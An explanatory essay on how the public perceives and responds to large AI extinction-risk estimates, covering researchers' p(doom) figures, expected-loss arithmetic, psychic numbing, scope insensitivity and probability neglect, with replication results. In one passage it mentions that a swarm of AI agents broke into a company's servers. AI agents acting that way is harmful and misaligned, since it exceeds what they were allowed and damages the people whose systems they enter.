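# How people perceive and respond to very large estimates of AI risk

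## What the estimates say and what a proportionate response would be

Many of the people who build or study artificial intelligence think there is a real chance that it will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Some of them put a number on that chance, usually called "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. The numbers are often 10% or more, and 10% of everyone alive is hundreds of millions of people. Whether the public's judgments, worry and actions match the size of these figures depends partly on psychology and partly on the figures themselves. Psychologists have studied for decades how people handle large losses and small probabilities, but mostly with money, lotteries and charity appeals, and much less with AI.

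### The argument of September 2026

Until recently, p(doom) was mostly jargon among people who work on AI. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, relying on a 2023 *New York Times* article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. It credits the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, with popularizing it.

It reached everyone else when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and, before that, at its rival OpenAI. He explained his decision on X, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Axios led with that line in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The passages quoted in the press gave a deadline but no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave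 as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that Hubinger was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. He later said that the risk from today's models remains low.

Other insiders also gave warnings, but without numbers. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers can't tell whether "meaningful" means 2% or 40%.

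Press coverage soon confused the two men's claims. L'Express later attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said that Anthropic researchers gave more than a 10% chance of extinction "this decade", though the article itself correctly gave Hubinger's timeframe as "within the next decade". Hubinger's deadline falls in September 2036, about six years after Coxon's. The summary had in effect combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, which made the claim more alarming than Hubinger's own.

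Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who thinks such predictions irresponsible, later put the count above 170 million (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) noted. In that year hundreds of researchers, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody has a good explanation of why this warning spread so widely and the earlier ones didn't. Tim Harford, in the *Financial Times*, suspected that Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" helped. He also suggested the timing, since a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the company Hugging Face in July.

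Axios compared a 10% p(doom) to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not yet know how to make it safe. Axios wrote that inside an AI company the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear a safety alarm. The comparison is loose because a nervous passenger can refuse to fly, while someone who reads Hubinger's post has nothing so simple to do.

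### Who has estimated what

Other prominent people in AI have given estimates similar to Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, said on BBC Newsnight a few days later that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the odds that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Axios reports that he earlier put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

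The broadest evidence on researchers' views comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business outlet, describes it in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies (a response rate of 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about the worst outcomes, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Richard Hanania, a political writer, notes that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. A factor of 25 between the quartiles is a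 lot of disagreement, but Hanania goes a little far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything, since half of the respondents to the question's three versions put the chance at 10% or higher. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underweights staff at the frontier companies, who publish less and less in those venues.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) is a forecasting panel in which AI systems make the forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for checking experts' predictions against events, takes part in the project. Harford reports AIRO's figures for a disaster on the scale of a tenth of the world's population.

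| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade (2036) | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade (2036) | 10% "not unreasonable" | International Business Times |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Quartiles 1%, 10%, 25% | Hanania |
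| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% | Harford |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |

The entries in the probability column answer different questions. Amodei's phrase could cover anything from extinction to a permanent dictatorship. The survey question, whose 2023 wording appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and a disempowered species may be alive and numerous. The wording also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share of researchers giving at least 10% in the 2023 round ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

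A 10% estimate can also refer to a far smaller event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about 1/8,000 of the deaths in human extinction, and a purely financial crash would also qualify as catastrophic. A headline saying that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe could accurately describe either this study or Hubinger's post, even though the two estimates are for very different events.

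### What kind of number this is

A probability here is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a 10% p(doom) is as confident of doom as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten balls. But nobody can count how often a species has built machines cleverer than itself and survived, so an estimate of doom has to come from argument, analogy and judgement. The AI Impacts survey warns that even experts may be inaccurate about a risk with no precedent, and Hinton said when he gave his 10% that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Harford says the ordinary way to check a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, but this works badly for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one.

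Degrees of belief still have to follow the rule that a wider event can't be less probable than a narrower event it contains. If AI kills everyone before the autumn of 2036, it has also killed a billion people before 2050, so nobody can consistently give the first event more than 10% and the second less than 5%. Hubinger and AIRO's forecasters therefore disagree, even though their estimates are for different outcomes and dates (on the natural reading that AIRO counts disasters that kill a billion people or more). By the same rule, anyone who gives extinction within a decade more than 10% must give at least as much to extinction or disempowerment at any time, which puts Hubinger in the upper half of the surveyed researchers. Amodei's 25% can't be compared in this way, because nobody knows which outcomes his estimate covers.

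### Expected loss

The expected loss from a risk is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Where several outcomes are possible, one multiplies each by its own probability and adds up the results. For extinction there is only one product to work out. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance that AI kills them all is an expected loss of

0.10 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000,000 lives.

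Hubinger said "over 10%", which makes 820 million a floor for his view.

The figure of 820 million deaths is an average over two possible outcomes, neither of which would kill that number of people. There is a 90% chance that AI kills nobody in this way and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. The average is useful for comparing risks. For example, a smaller AI failure, such as a fault in software that runs a region's hospitals, might have a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people. Its expected loss would be 0.5 × 1,000, or 500 lives. The hospital fault would rank first by probability alone, but extinction would kill 8.2 million times as many people. Even though extinction is only a fifth as likely, its expected loss is 1.64 million times as great.

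The expected loss is proportional to the estimated probability. If the outcome is death for everyone, the expected loss is 82 million lives at 1%, the survey's lower quartile, and about 2 billion at 25%. That assumption is a big one for the survey because of the disempowerment clause. Proportionality also means that, for anyone who defers to researchers as a group and gives every respondent equal weight, the right multiplier is the mean of their answers (18.3%) rather than the median (10%). Using the mean raises the expected loss to 1.5 billion lives, and a minority with very high estimates accounts for much of the increase.

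Even the most reassuring row of the table gives a large number of expected deaths. A 0.5% chance of a billion deaths, the upper limit of AIRO's figure for 2030, is 5 million expected deaths, or ten thousand times the hospital fault. People who accept this arithmetic therefore tend to think the dispute over exact percentages matters less than it seems to. Others distrust the arithmetic because almost any probability produces an enormous number when everyone's life is at stake.

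### What would count as proportionate

A proportionate response grows in step with expected loss, so that twice the expected loss draws twice the concern, money or effort. But a person may know that 820 million is far more than 500, and roughly how much more, without feeling correspondingly more concerned. Even if they do, that concern may not lead to action, such as votes, donations, laws or a change of job.

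The AI Impacts survey asked the same population about judgement, concern and action. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%. Portfolio reports that 46% of respondents thought the prospect of a very powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 83% said so of AI making false information easier to spread. On action, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but respondents split almost evenly over the pace of development: 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. One shouldn't read too much into the gap between the answers on judgement and concern, because fake videos are already here, the extinction question had no deadline, and a person can reasonably worry more about what is under way. Still, the 10% alone would not have been enough to predict the answers on concern and action.

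Something similar seems to be true inside the companies. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that firms keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is one insider's account of his colleagues, but if he is right, people at these companies already judge the risk to be serious and worry about it, and the companies fail to act for reasons that have little to do with how anyone perceives numbers.

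The "in step" definition makes more sense as a standard for judgement and for what whole societies spend than for one person's feelings or money. No one can be 1.64 million times as worried about extinction as about the hospital fault, and a person who was even 1,640 times as worried would not function. Someone who would give a dollar to prevent the fault would, by that standard, have to give $1.64 million to prevent extinction.

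A sensible budget depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from the total expected loss. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 82,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify a very large programme if anyone could show that it would achieve that reduction. If no one can, spending may be modest despite a vast expected loss without anyone having misjudged anything.

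Some people who take the risk seriously don't think the response should be proportional to the estimate. One commenter on Hanania's article argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because the aim either way is to reduce the chance by a few orders of magnitude. A strictly proportionate response would require eight and a half times as much effort at 17%. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* also uses a threshold. It argues that urgent research and precaution are warranted if there is a 1% chance that, within a decade, humanity will build technology it could not be confident of surviving. This is a weaker premise than a 1% chance of extinction, since humanity might build the technology and survive it. On a threshold view, someone whose support for regulation stays the same when the estimate rises from 2% to 17% may be reasoning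 well, but a test for proportionality would classify them as insensitive to the number.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Judged by expected loss alone, a certain loss of 820 million people is exactly as bad as a 10% chance of losing all 8.2 billion. Many people would disagree, but they would differ on which is worse. A risk-averse person, who will accept a worse average to avoid the worst case, would take the certain loss because 7.4 billion people survive it. Another person would take the gamble for its 90% chance that nobody dies, and neither would be making an arithmetic mistake. For risk-averse people, the 820 million figure understates how much the extinction risk matters.

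The death count also leaves out future generations. A disaster that kills 8.1 billion people and one that kills all 8.2 billion differ by little more than 1% in deaths, but the first leaves a hundred million survivors who may rebuild, and the second leaves nobody. People who think that those not yet born matter will say the count omits most of what extinction would destroy, while people who think nobody is wronged by never existing will say it is about right. Survey respondents presumably include both groups, and researchers can't distinguish them with a question that mentions only the number of deaths.

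Expected loss leaves out the benefits that people would forgo by slowing or stopping AI. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. For them, AI is a gamble with a large upside, and the decision would have to take into account benefits such as better medicine or protection against other disasters. AIRO's forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, a risk that a helpful AI could reduce. Another commenter on Hanania's article objects that an AI able to cure every disease would be equally able to kill everyone, so nobody can have the upside without the danger. That may be true of the most ambitious benefits, but it is less obviously true of ordinary ones,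 which might not require superhuman AI.

There are three main views of how people respond to these figures. The first is that people react too little, because their feelings don't grow in proportion to losses this large. The second is that people react too much, because a vivid catastrophe makes them overlook its small probability. The third is that the figures are too poorly supported to justify a proportionate reaction at all. People who hold these views disagree about whether someone who states a 10% risk believes that number; whether concern depends on the number of lives, the probability, or neither; whether concern leads to action; and how much evidence a probability needs before anyone uses it to calculate expected losses.

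## The view that very large losses are felt too little

Paul Slovic (2007), a psychologist at the University of Oregon, asked in *If I look at the mass I will never act* why decent people and their governments have repeatedly failed to stop genocides. He thinks a large part of the reason is that even very high death tolls don't produce the feeling that gets people to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied the same idea to the end of the world in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, arguing that human emotions can't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. If both are right, someone can believe an estimate of 820 million expected deaths and feel roughly what they would feel about a far smaller disaster.

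### Feeling and counting

If every life is worth the same, saving a thousand people is worth a thousand times as much as saving one. Slovic accepts this as a reasonable standard. He also allows for a second standard, on which the largest losses are worse than the number of deaths alone implies, because they threaten the survival of a whole community. Extinction is the extreme case, so by the second standard even a response proportional to the number of deaths would be too weak.

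Slovic argues that, in practice, people value each additional life less as the number at risk grows. Emotions evolved to protect people and their small groups from dangers they could see, so they respond quickly to a face or an animal in the bushes but only weakly to numbers. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." Slovic calls this psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used for the way people in Hiroshima stopped feeling after the bomb. Numbing helped rescue workers carry on, but Slovic thinks it leads people who read about a distant massacre to do nothing.

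Slovic offers the killings in Darfur as evidence from outside the laboratory. The evening news on the American network ABC covered them for 18 minutes in all of 2004, NBC's for five and CBS's for three. The Indian Ocean tsunami in December of that year also killed a great many people, but it drew more than $1 billion in private donations. Slovic attributes the difference to vivid coverage. That seems plausible, though it means that a high death toll doesn't by itself make people indifferent. His examples support the weaker claim that people respond to images and stories, and that the toll adds little.

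When a possible disaster grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million, Yudkowsky writes, nobody becomes ten times as determined to stop it. The worst catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions, and he suspects that anything much larger triggers a different way of thinking. People who would never hurt a child, he says, hear about extinction and remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Numbing alone wouldn't produce that remark, since a numbed person still thinks the deaths are bad. He bases this on his own observation and cites no experiment. He has better evidence for a related point, that past experience limits how large a disaster people take seriously. Studies found that flood plain managers treat the worst recent flood as about the worst they need to worry about, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

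### The value function

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under uncertainty, gives the idea of numbing a mathematical form. Its value function turns the size of a loss into how bad the loss feels:

v(x) = −λ·x^α

Here x is the size of the loss. The exponent α sets how fast sensitivity diminishes. When α = 1, each further unit hurts as much as the one before, and the further α falls below 1, the less each extra unit adds. The multiplier λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, using students' choices between money gambles. With those values, losing $100 has a felt value of about −129 and losing $200 about −238, so doubling the loss makes it feel 1.84 times as bad.

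When one compares two losses λ cancels out, so only α matters. A loss a million times larger feels

1,000,000^0.88 ≈ 190,000 times worse.

That is less than a million, but too large to call numbness. At α = 0.3, the same loss feels only about 63 times worse. Extinction would cause 8.2 million times as many deaths as the hospital software fault. It would feel about 1.2 million times as bad at α = 0.88 and about 120 times as bad at α = 0.3. These figures leave out the probabilities, which prospect theory also adjusts.

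The curve also implies that saving the same number of people feels less valuable in a bigger disaster. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) compares cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 with cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. On the value function, saving a thousand people in the smaller disaster is worth about 1.7 times as much as in the larger one at α = 0.88, and about 19 times as much at α = 0.3. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which exponent applies to lives.

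### Birds, wilderness and drinking water

In the best-known test, a 1993 study that Yudkowsky describes, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and that nets over the ponds would save them. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average, the groups said they would accept tax increases of $80, $78 and $88 to pay for the nets.

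Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The largest version had a hundred times as many birds as the smallest, but the answer was only 1.1 times as large. If the answer grows as a power of the number of birds, the exponent is ln(1.1)/ln(100), or about 0.02. If feelings about human deaths followed the same exponent, a disaster a million times larger would feel only about a third worse.

Studies on other subjects found more sensitivity than this, but not much. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell varied the number of deaths from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of about 600, and the amount people would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. In an experiment that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite, people judged the size of wars from their death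 tolls, and the best-fitting exponent was 0.32. (The paper says that a war with nine times the deaths therefore seemed about three times as large. At 0.32 it would seem only twice as large.)

| What varied | What people gave | Exponent | How much worse a loss a million times larger would feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Choices between gambles | 0.88 | 190,000 times |
| Deaths in a war | Judgements of the war's size | 0.32 | 83 times |
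| Deaths from drinking water | Willingness to pay | 0.22 | 20 times |
| Wilderness areas | Willingness to pay | 0.06 | 2.3 times |
| Migrating birds | Willingness to pay | 0.02 | 1.3 times |

The bottom three exponents are rough because they are based on the smallest and largest versions in each study and on the assumption that dollars directly measure feeling. The last column also extrapolates every study well beyond the sizes its participants saw.

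Even so, the gap between 0.88 and the rest is too wide for ordinary diminishing sensitivity to money to explain. On the curve measured on money, losing a hundred times as many birds should feel about 58 times worse. The amount people would pay should rise even more, because a payment is also a loss and people feel it along the same curve. If both curves have the same exponent, they cancel, and people should pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds. Their answers were flat instead, so prospect theory's well-known estimates are the wrong numbers to cite as an explanation for indifference to mass death.

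Kahneman and his colleagues thought people were reacting to a mental image of one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. The number of birds adds a little to that reaction but does not multiply it. There are two rival explanations. People may be paying for the "warm glow" of having done something good, which is worth the same to them however many birds there are. Or they may have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and give it as their answer to any question about an environmental problem. If either rival explanation is right, the $80 is a poor measure of how bad people think it is for birds to drown.

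A more basic objection from economists is that people can't pay more than they have. To stay in proportion, the group that read about 200,000 birds would have had to offer $8,000 a year in extra tax. Few households could afford that, so refusing to pay it isn't a sign of numbness. But income only limits the largest offers. It doesn't explain why people offered $2 less when the number of birds first rose tenfold, or why an answer about drinking water went no higher than $15.23.

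### The refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues avoided the problem of income by having students decide how to spend money that was not their own. In the summer of 1994, more than a million Rwandans had fled to Zaire, where cholera was killing many of them. The researchers asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country and to compare aid programmes two at a time. Two of the programmes would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a programme for roads or jobs, never with the other water programme.

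On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers meant preferring the refugees, the small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20, a modest difference. But when asked directly at the end, 44% of participants said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

The second study had 162 students rate the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On average, they rated the benefit 6.46 out of 8 when the plane went to a small camp and 4.54 when it went to a large one. They would have sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. The researchers doubt that many students had practical reasons for preferring the small camps, such as the risk that scarce water might start a riot in a huge camp or that disease might spread faster there. Both dangers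 would be worst in a large camp that had received little help so far, but the students marked down the large camps just as much when most of the water they needed had already arrived.

In the third study, 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds of them required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. If a single person gave both answers and valued the two rescues equally, that person's value function would have an exponent of about 0.24, close to the figure for drinking water. Another 28% of the students gave the same number whatever the disease, and their median was 100.

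The same students then saw the numbers for three treatments side by side. One saved 10,000 people out of 15,000, another 15,000 out of 160,000, and the last 20,000 out of 290,000. More than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by lives saved, and only 16% by the proportion saved. (The shares printed in the paper add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong, but the shift is large either way.) Similarly, in the experiment on wars, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people saw the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, which means their responses became almost exactly proportionate.

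This is a serious problem for the claim that people *cannot* feel or judge the difference between large numbers, because they can at least judge it when someone presents the numbers helpfully. Slovic's side can reply that the news seldom does. A person who came across Evan Hubinger's "10%" in September saw one figure with no smaller disaster beside it for comparison. The reply is fair, but it implies that numbing is something better presentation might partly cure, rather than a limit of the human mind.

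A more damaging problem is that the first refugee study failed to replicate. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat the first two studies. They ran the first one three times, and each time they found the opposite effect, which they call sensitization. FORRT's public atlas of replication attempts lists the overall outcome for *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* as mixed. A result from 54 students that reversed in three later attempts shouldn't carry much weight, however often people cite it. Ziano and colleagues did not try to repeat the third study, and the difference it found between separate and joint judgements is the more useful result anyway.

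### From one victim to many

On a curve that flattens, more deaths still feel at least as bad as fewer. Slovic thought that apathy about genocide needed a stronger explanation, so he proposed another model, in which compassion is greatest for a single victim, starts to fall at two and collapses once the victims become a statistic. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also distinguishes between concern that levels off and concern that declines. Telling people that AI threatens all 8.2 billion of them would add little to their concern if it levels off, and would reduce it if it declines.

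The evidence for a collapse came from charity appeals. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israelis to help raise 1.5 million shekels to treat either one sick child or a group of eight, and people gave far more to the single child. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people could give up to $5 of their earnings to a charity. They gave much more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading that food shortages affected millions of Africans. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations. Slovic and two colleagues then found that Swedish students gave less to Rokia and a boy named Moussa together than to either child alone.

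Even in these studies, people answered differently when they compared the options directly. When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between one child and the other seven, 69% chose the seven.

Recent replications have not supported this work. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) closely replicated one of Kogut and Ritov's 2005 experiments with 2,003 Americans and found no support for the idea that people respond more strongly to a single identified victim. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the Rokia experiment, and FORRT's entry for *Sympathy and callousness* lists that attempt as failed. Whether people read about Rokia or the statistics explained between 0% and 0.3% of the variation in the results.

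These failures greatly weaken the case that concern collapses, but they do less to weaken the case that it levels off. If people give the same amount to one girl as to a famine that threatens millions, the number of victims still hasn't affected how much they give, though perhaps it shouldn't. Small donations are a poor measure of how bad people think a catastrophe is. Five dollars feeds about as many children in either case, so a donor who thinks about what the money will achieve has no reason to give more to the larger crisis.

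Researchers also disagree about why compassion fades when it does. Slovic argues that feeling runs out because people have a limited capacity for it. In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested a different explanation, that people hold their feelings back. The second explanation is a little more hopeful, since people who avoid a feeling are still able to have it.

### Extinction and near-extinction

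Extinction differs from the bird and refugee examples because it also ends humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, explains that Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the near-total war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone destroys all that humanity could have become.

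Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, put a version of the comparison to 2,507 people, who were British students and members of the public in Britain and the United States. In their version, the near-total catastrophe killed 80% of the world's population. Participants agreed that human extinction needs preventing but, as Parfit had guessed, they did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover.

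Schubert and colleagues found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal rather than human, when human extinction involved less direct harm to anyone alive, when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering, and so think less about the long term.

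The main result isn't good evidence of further numbing, because people who count deaths in exact proportion would also judge the first step in the comparison to be worse. That step kills 80% of humanity and the second kills the remaining 20%, so they would call the first four times as bad. The people in this study may have counted deaths accurately but left out future generations, either because they don't think the unborn matter or because they hadn't thought of them. The effect of the prompt suggests that some hadn't thought of them.

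"A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" probably makes people think of mass death rather than the loss of humanity's future. Someone who thinks that loss is most of the harm in extinction will therefore find the public's reaction too weak, even if people respond in exact proportion to the number of deaths.

### Why a 10% risk may not feel frightening

The view appeared in the debate over AI that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. Joe Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next 50 years. Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, thinks most people would hold off. Hubinger gave at least as high a chance that AI would kill everyone, within a much shorter time, and AI development continues rapidly.

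He explains this by saying that people judge a risk by how it makes them feel. The word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while "AI" suggests a handy tool, or at worst a film such as *Terminator 2*, so even a high probability seems abstract and remote. Kahneman gave a similar explanation for the answers about the oil ponds, which was that people's reactions depended on the picture in their heads, in that case a dying bird. AI extinction brings hardly any picture to mind.

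Yudkowsky's chapter offers some support for this. It describes experiments in which Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who came to think the benefits were greater also came to think the risks were smaller, though the information had no bearing on the risks. Yudkowsky admits that he once did the same. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". Anyone who uses a chatbot every day and likes it may be in a similar position. That inference applies a finding about other technologies to AI, and Wiggins has no data of his own on AI.

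Wiggins's comparison also counts against the idea that the size of the loss numbs people. The imaginary power plant would kill the same number of people as AI would. If nobody can feel the difference between thousands of deaths and billions, people should be as calm about the plant as they are about AI. So if Wiggins is right that they would refuse the plant, diminishing sensitivity can't explain why AI feels less frightening. At most, it could explain why human extinction by AI feels hardly worse than a smaller AI disaster.

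A simpler difference between Wiggins's two cases may be that readers have to accept the 10% as fact in the thought experiment, whereas Hubinger's 10% is one man's opinion about something that has never happened. Wiggins mentions that some people are unworried because they find the claims preposterous, but then sets them aside. Nobody knows how many unworried people fall into this group, and disbelieving a number is different from being numb to it.

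Wiggins expects that quoting probabilities will change little until AI causes harm that people notice in their own lives, such as a long power cut or a serious data breach. The events of September only partly fit this prediction. Coxon's post drew an enormous number of views without any such harm to its readers, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier. But views measure attention, and people can see a warning and feel very little.

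An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell different groups that AI has a 10% chance of killing a million people, a billion people or everyone, and ask each group how worried it is and what it would give up to prevent the disaster. Nearly equal answers across the groups would match the result for the migrating birds. To test Wiggins's idea, researchers could keep the number of deaths the same and vary how vividly they describe the deaths. They could also show another group all three death tolls together, to see whether comparison helps as much with AI as it did with diseases.

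If numbing carries over to AI, it could affect people's judgements about policy as well as their fear. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save an expected 82,000 lives, which is a ten-thousandth of the expected deaths at a 10% risk. A person who judges by proportions would consider that negligible, although it is 18 times as many lives as either of the refugee programmes would have saved.

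## The view that small chances of catastrophe are feared too much

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has argued for more than twenty years that when a danger is frightening enough, people think about how bad the outcome would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. In his account, set out in *Probability Neglect* (2002), voters then demand protection, and governments spend heavily to prevent unlikely disasters. If he is right, and if extinction by AI frightens people, a 1% chance of it might alarm them nearly as much as a 50% chance.

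### Fear without probabilities

Sunstein wrote soon after the attacks of September 2001, when Americans were giving up air travel, buying gas masks and asking for Cipro, an antibiotic against anthrax that most experts thought unnecessary. In one of his examples, people take the train after a plane crash while admitting that the risk of flying is extremely small. They already know the risk is small, which helps explain why he thinks statistics do so little to calm them.

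His main evidence is a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to get out of a study that might end in a $20 penalty or, for other participants, in a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so it rose by only about 43% when the shock was 99 times as likely.

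Those shocks were imaginary, but people's bodies seem to react in much the same way to the prospect of a real one. In studies Sunstein describes, people waited through a countdown to a possible shock. A stronger shock produced a stronger physiological reaction, but its probability had no effect. In another study, people named the most they would pay for various risky investments. Their prices reflected the probabilities, but their reported worry barely did. Someone may therefore act sensibly on a probability while feeling as worried as if they had never heard it. A survey that measures only worry would make that person look irrational.

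Sunstein's own experiment gives weaker support. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, the mean payment rose from $71 at a risk of one in a million to $194 at one in 100,000, an increase of 173%. When the description emphasized how gruesome and painful the cancer was, the mean rose from $133 to $241, or 81%. Sunstein had predicted that the second increase would be smaller, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

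Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, later reported that payments to remove a vividly described arsenic risk "did not vary" with a tenfold change in its size. If this is the same experiment, the statement is true of the medians, which were both $100, but not of the means. In the 2002 figures, the students as a whole paid only about twice as much to remove a risk ten times as large, so they were fairly insensitive to probability. But these figures can't show that the gruesome description made them less sensitive.

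Peter Sandman and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, a natural radioactive gas, which doesn't. Even when the two risks were identical, people saw the nuclear waste as more threatening and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with everyday risk levels reduced the effect of outrage, but it still equalled that of about a 2,000-fold difference.

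Two findings about other risks are also relevant to a public argument over p(doom). When W. Kip Viscusi gave people a high estimate of a danger from one party and a low estimate from another, they trusted the high one more, whether it came from industry or from government. This suggests that a reader who saw both Hubinger's 10% and AIRO's far lower figures would lean towards Hubinger's. People also grow more concerned about an unlikely danger when they discuss it, even if most of what they hear is reassuring. Sunstein argues that this is because talking about a danger makes it easier to picture.

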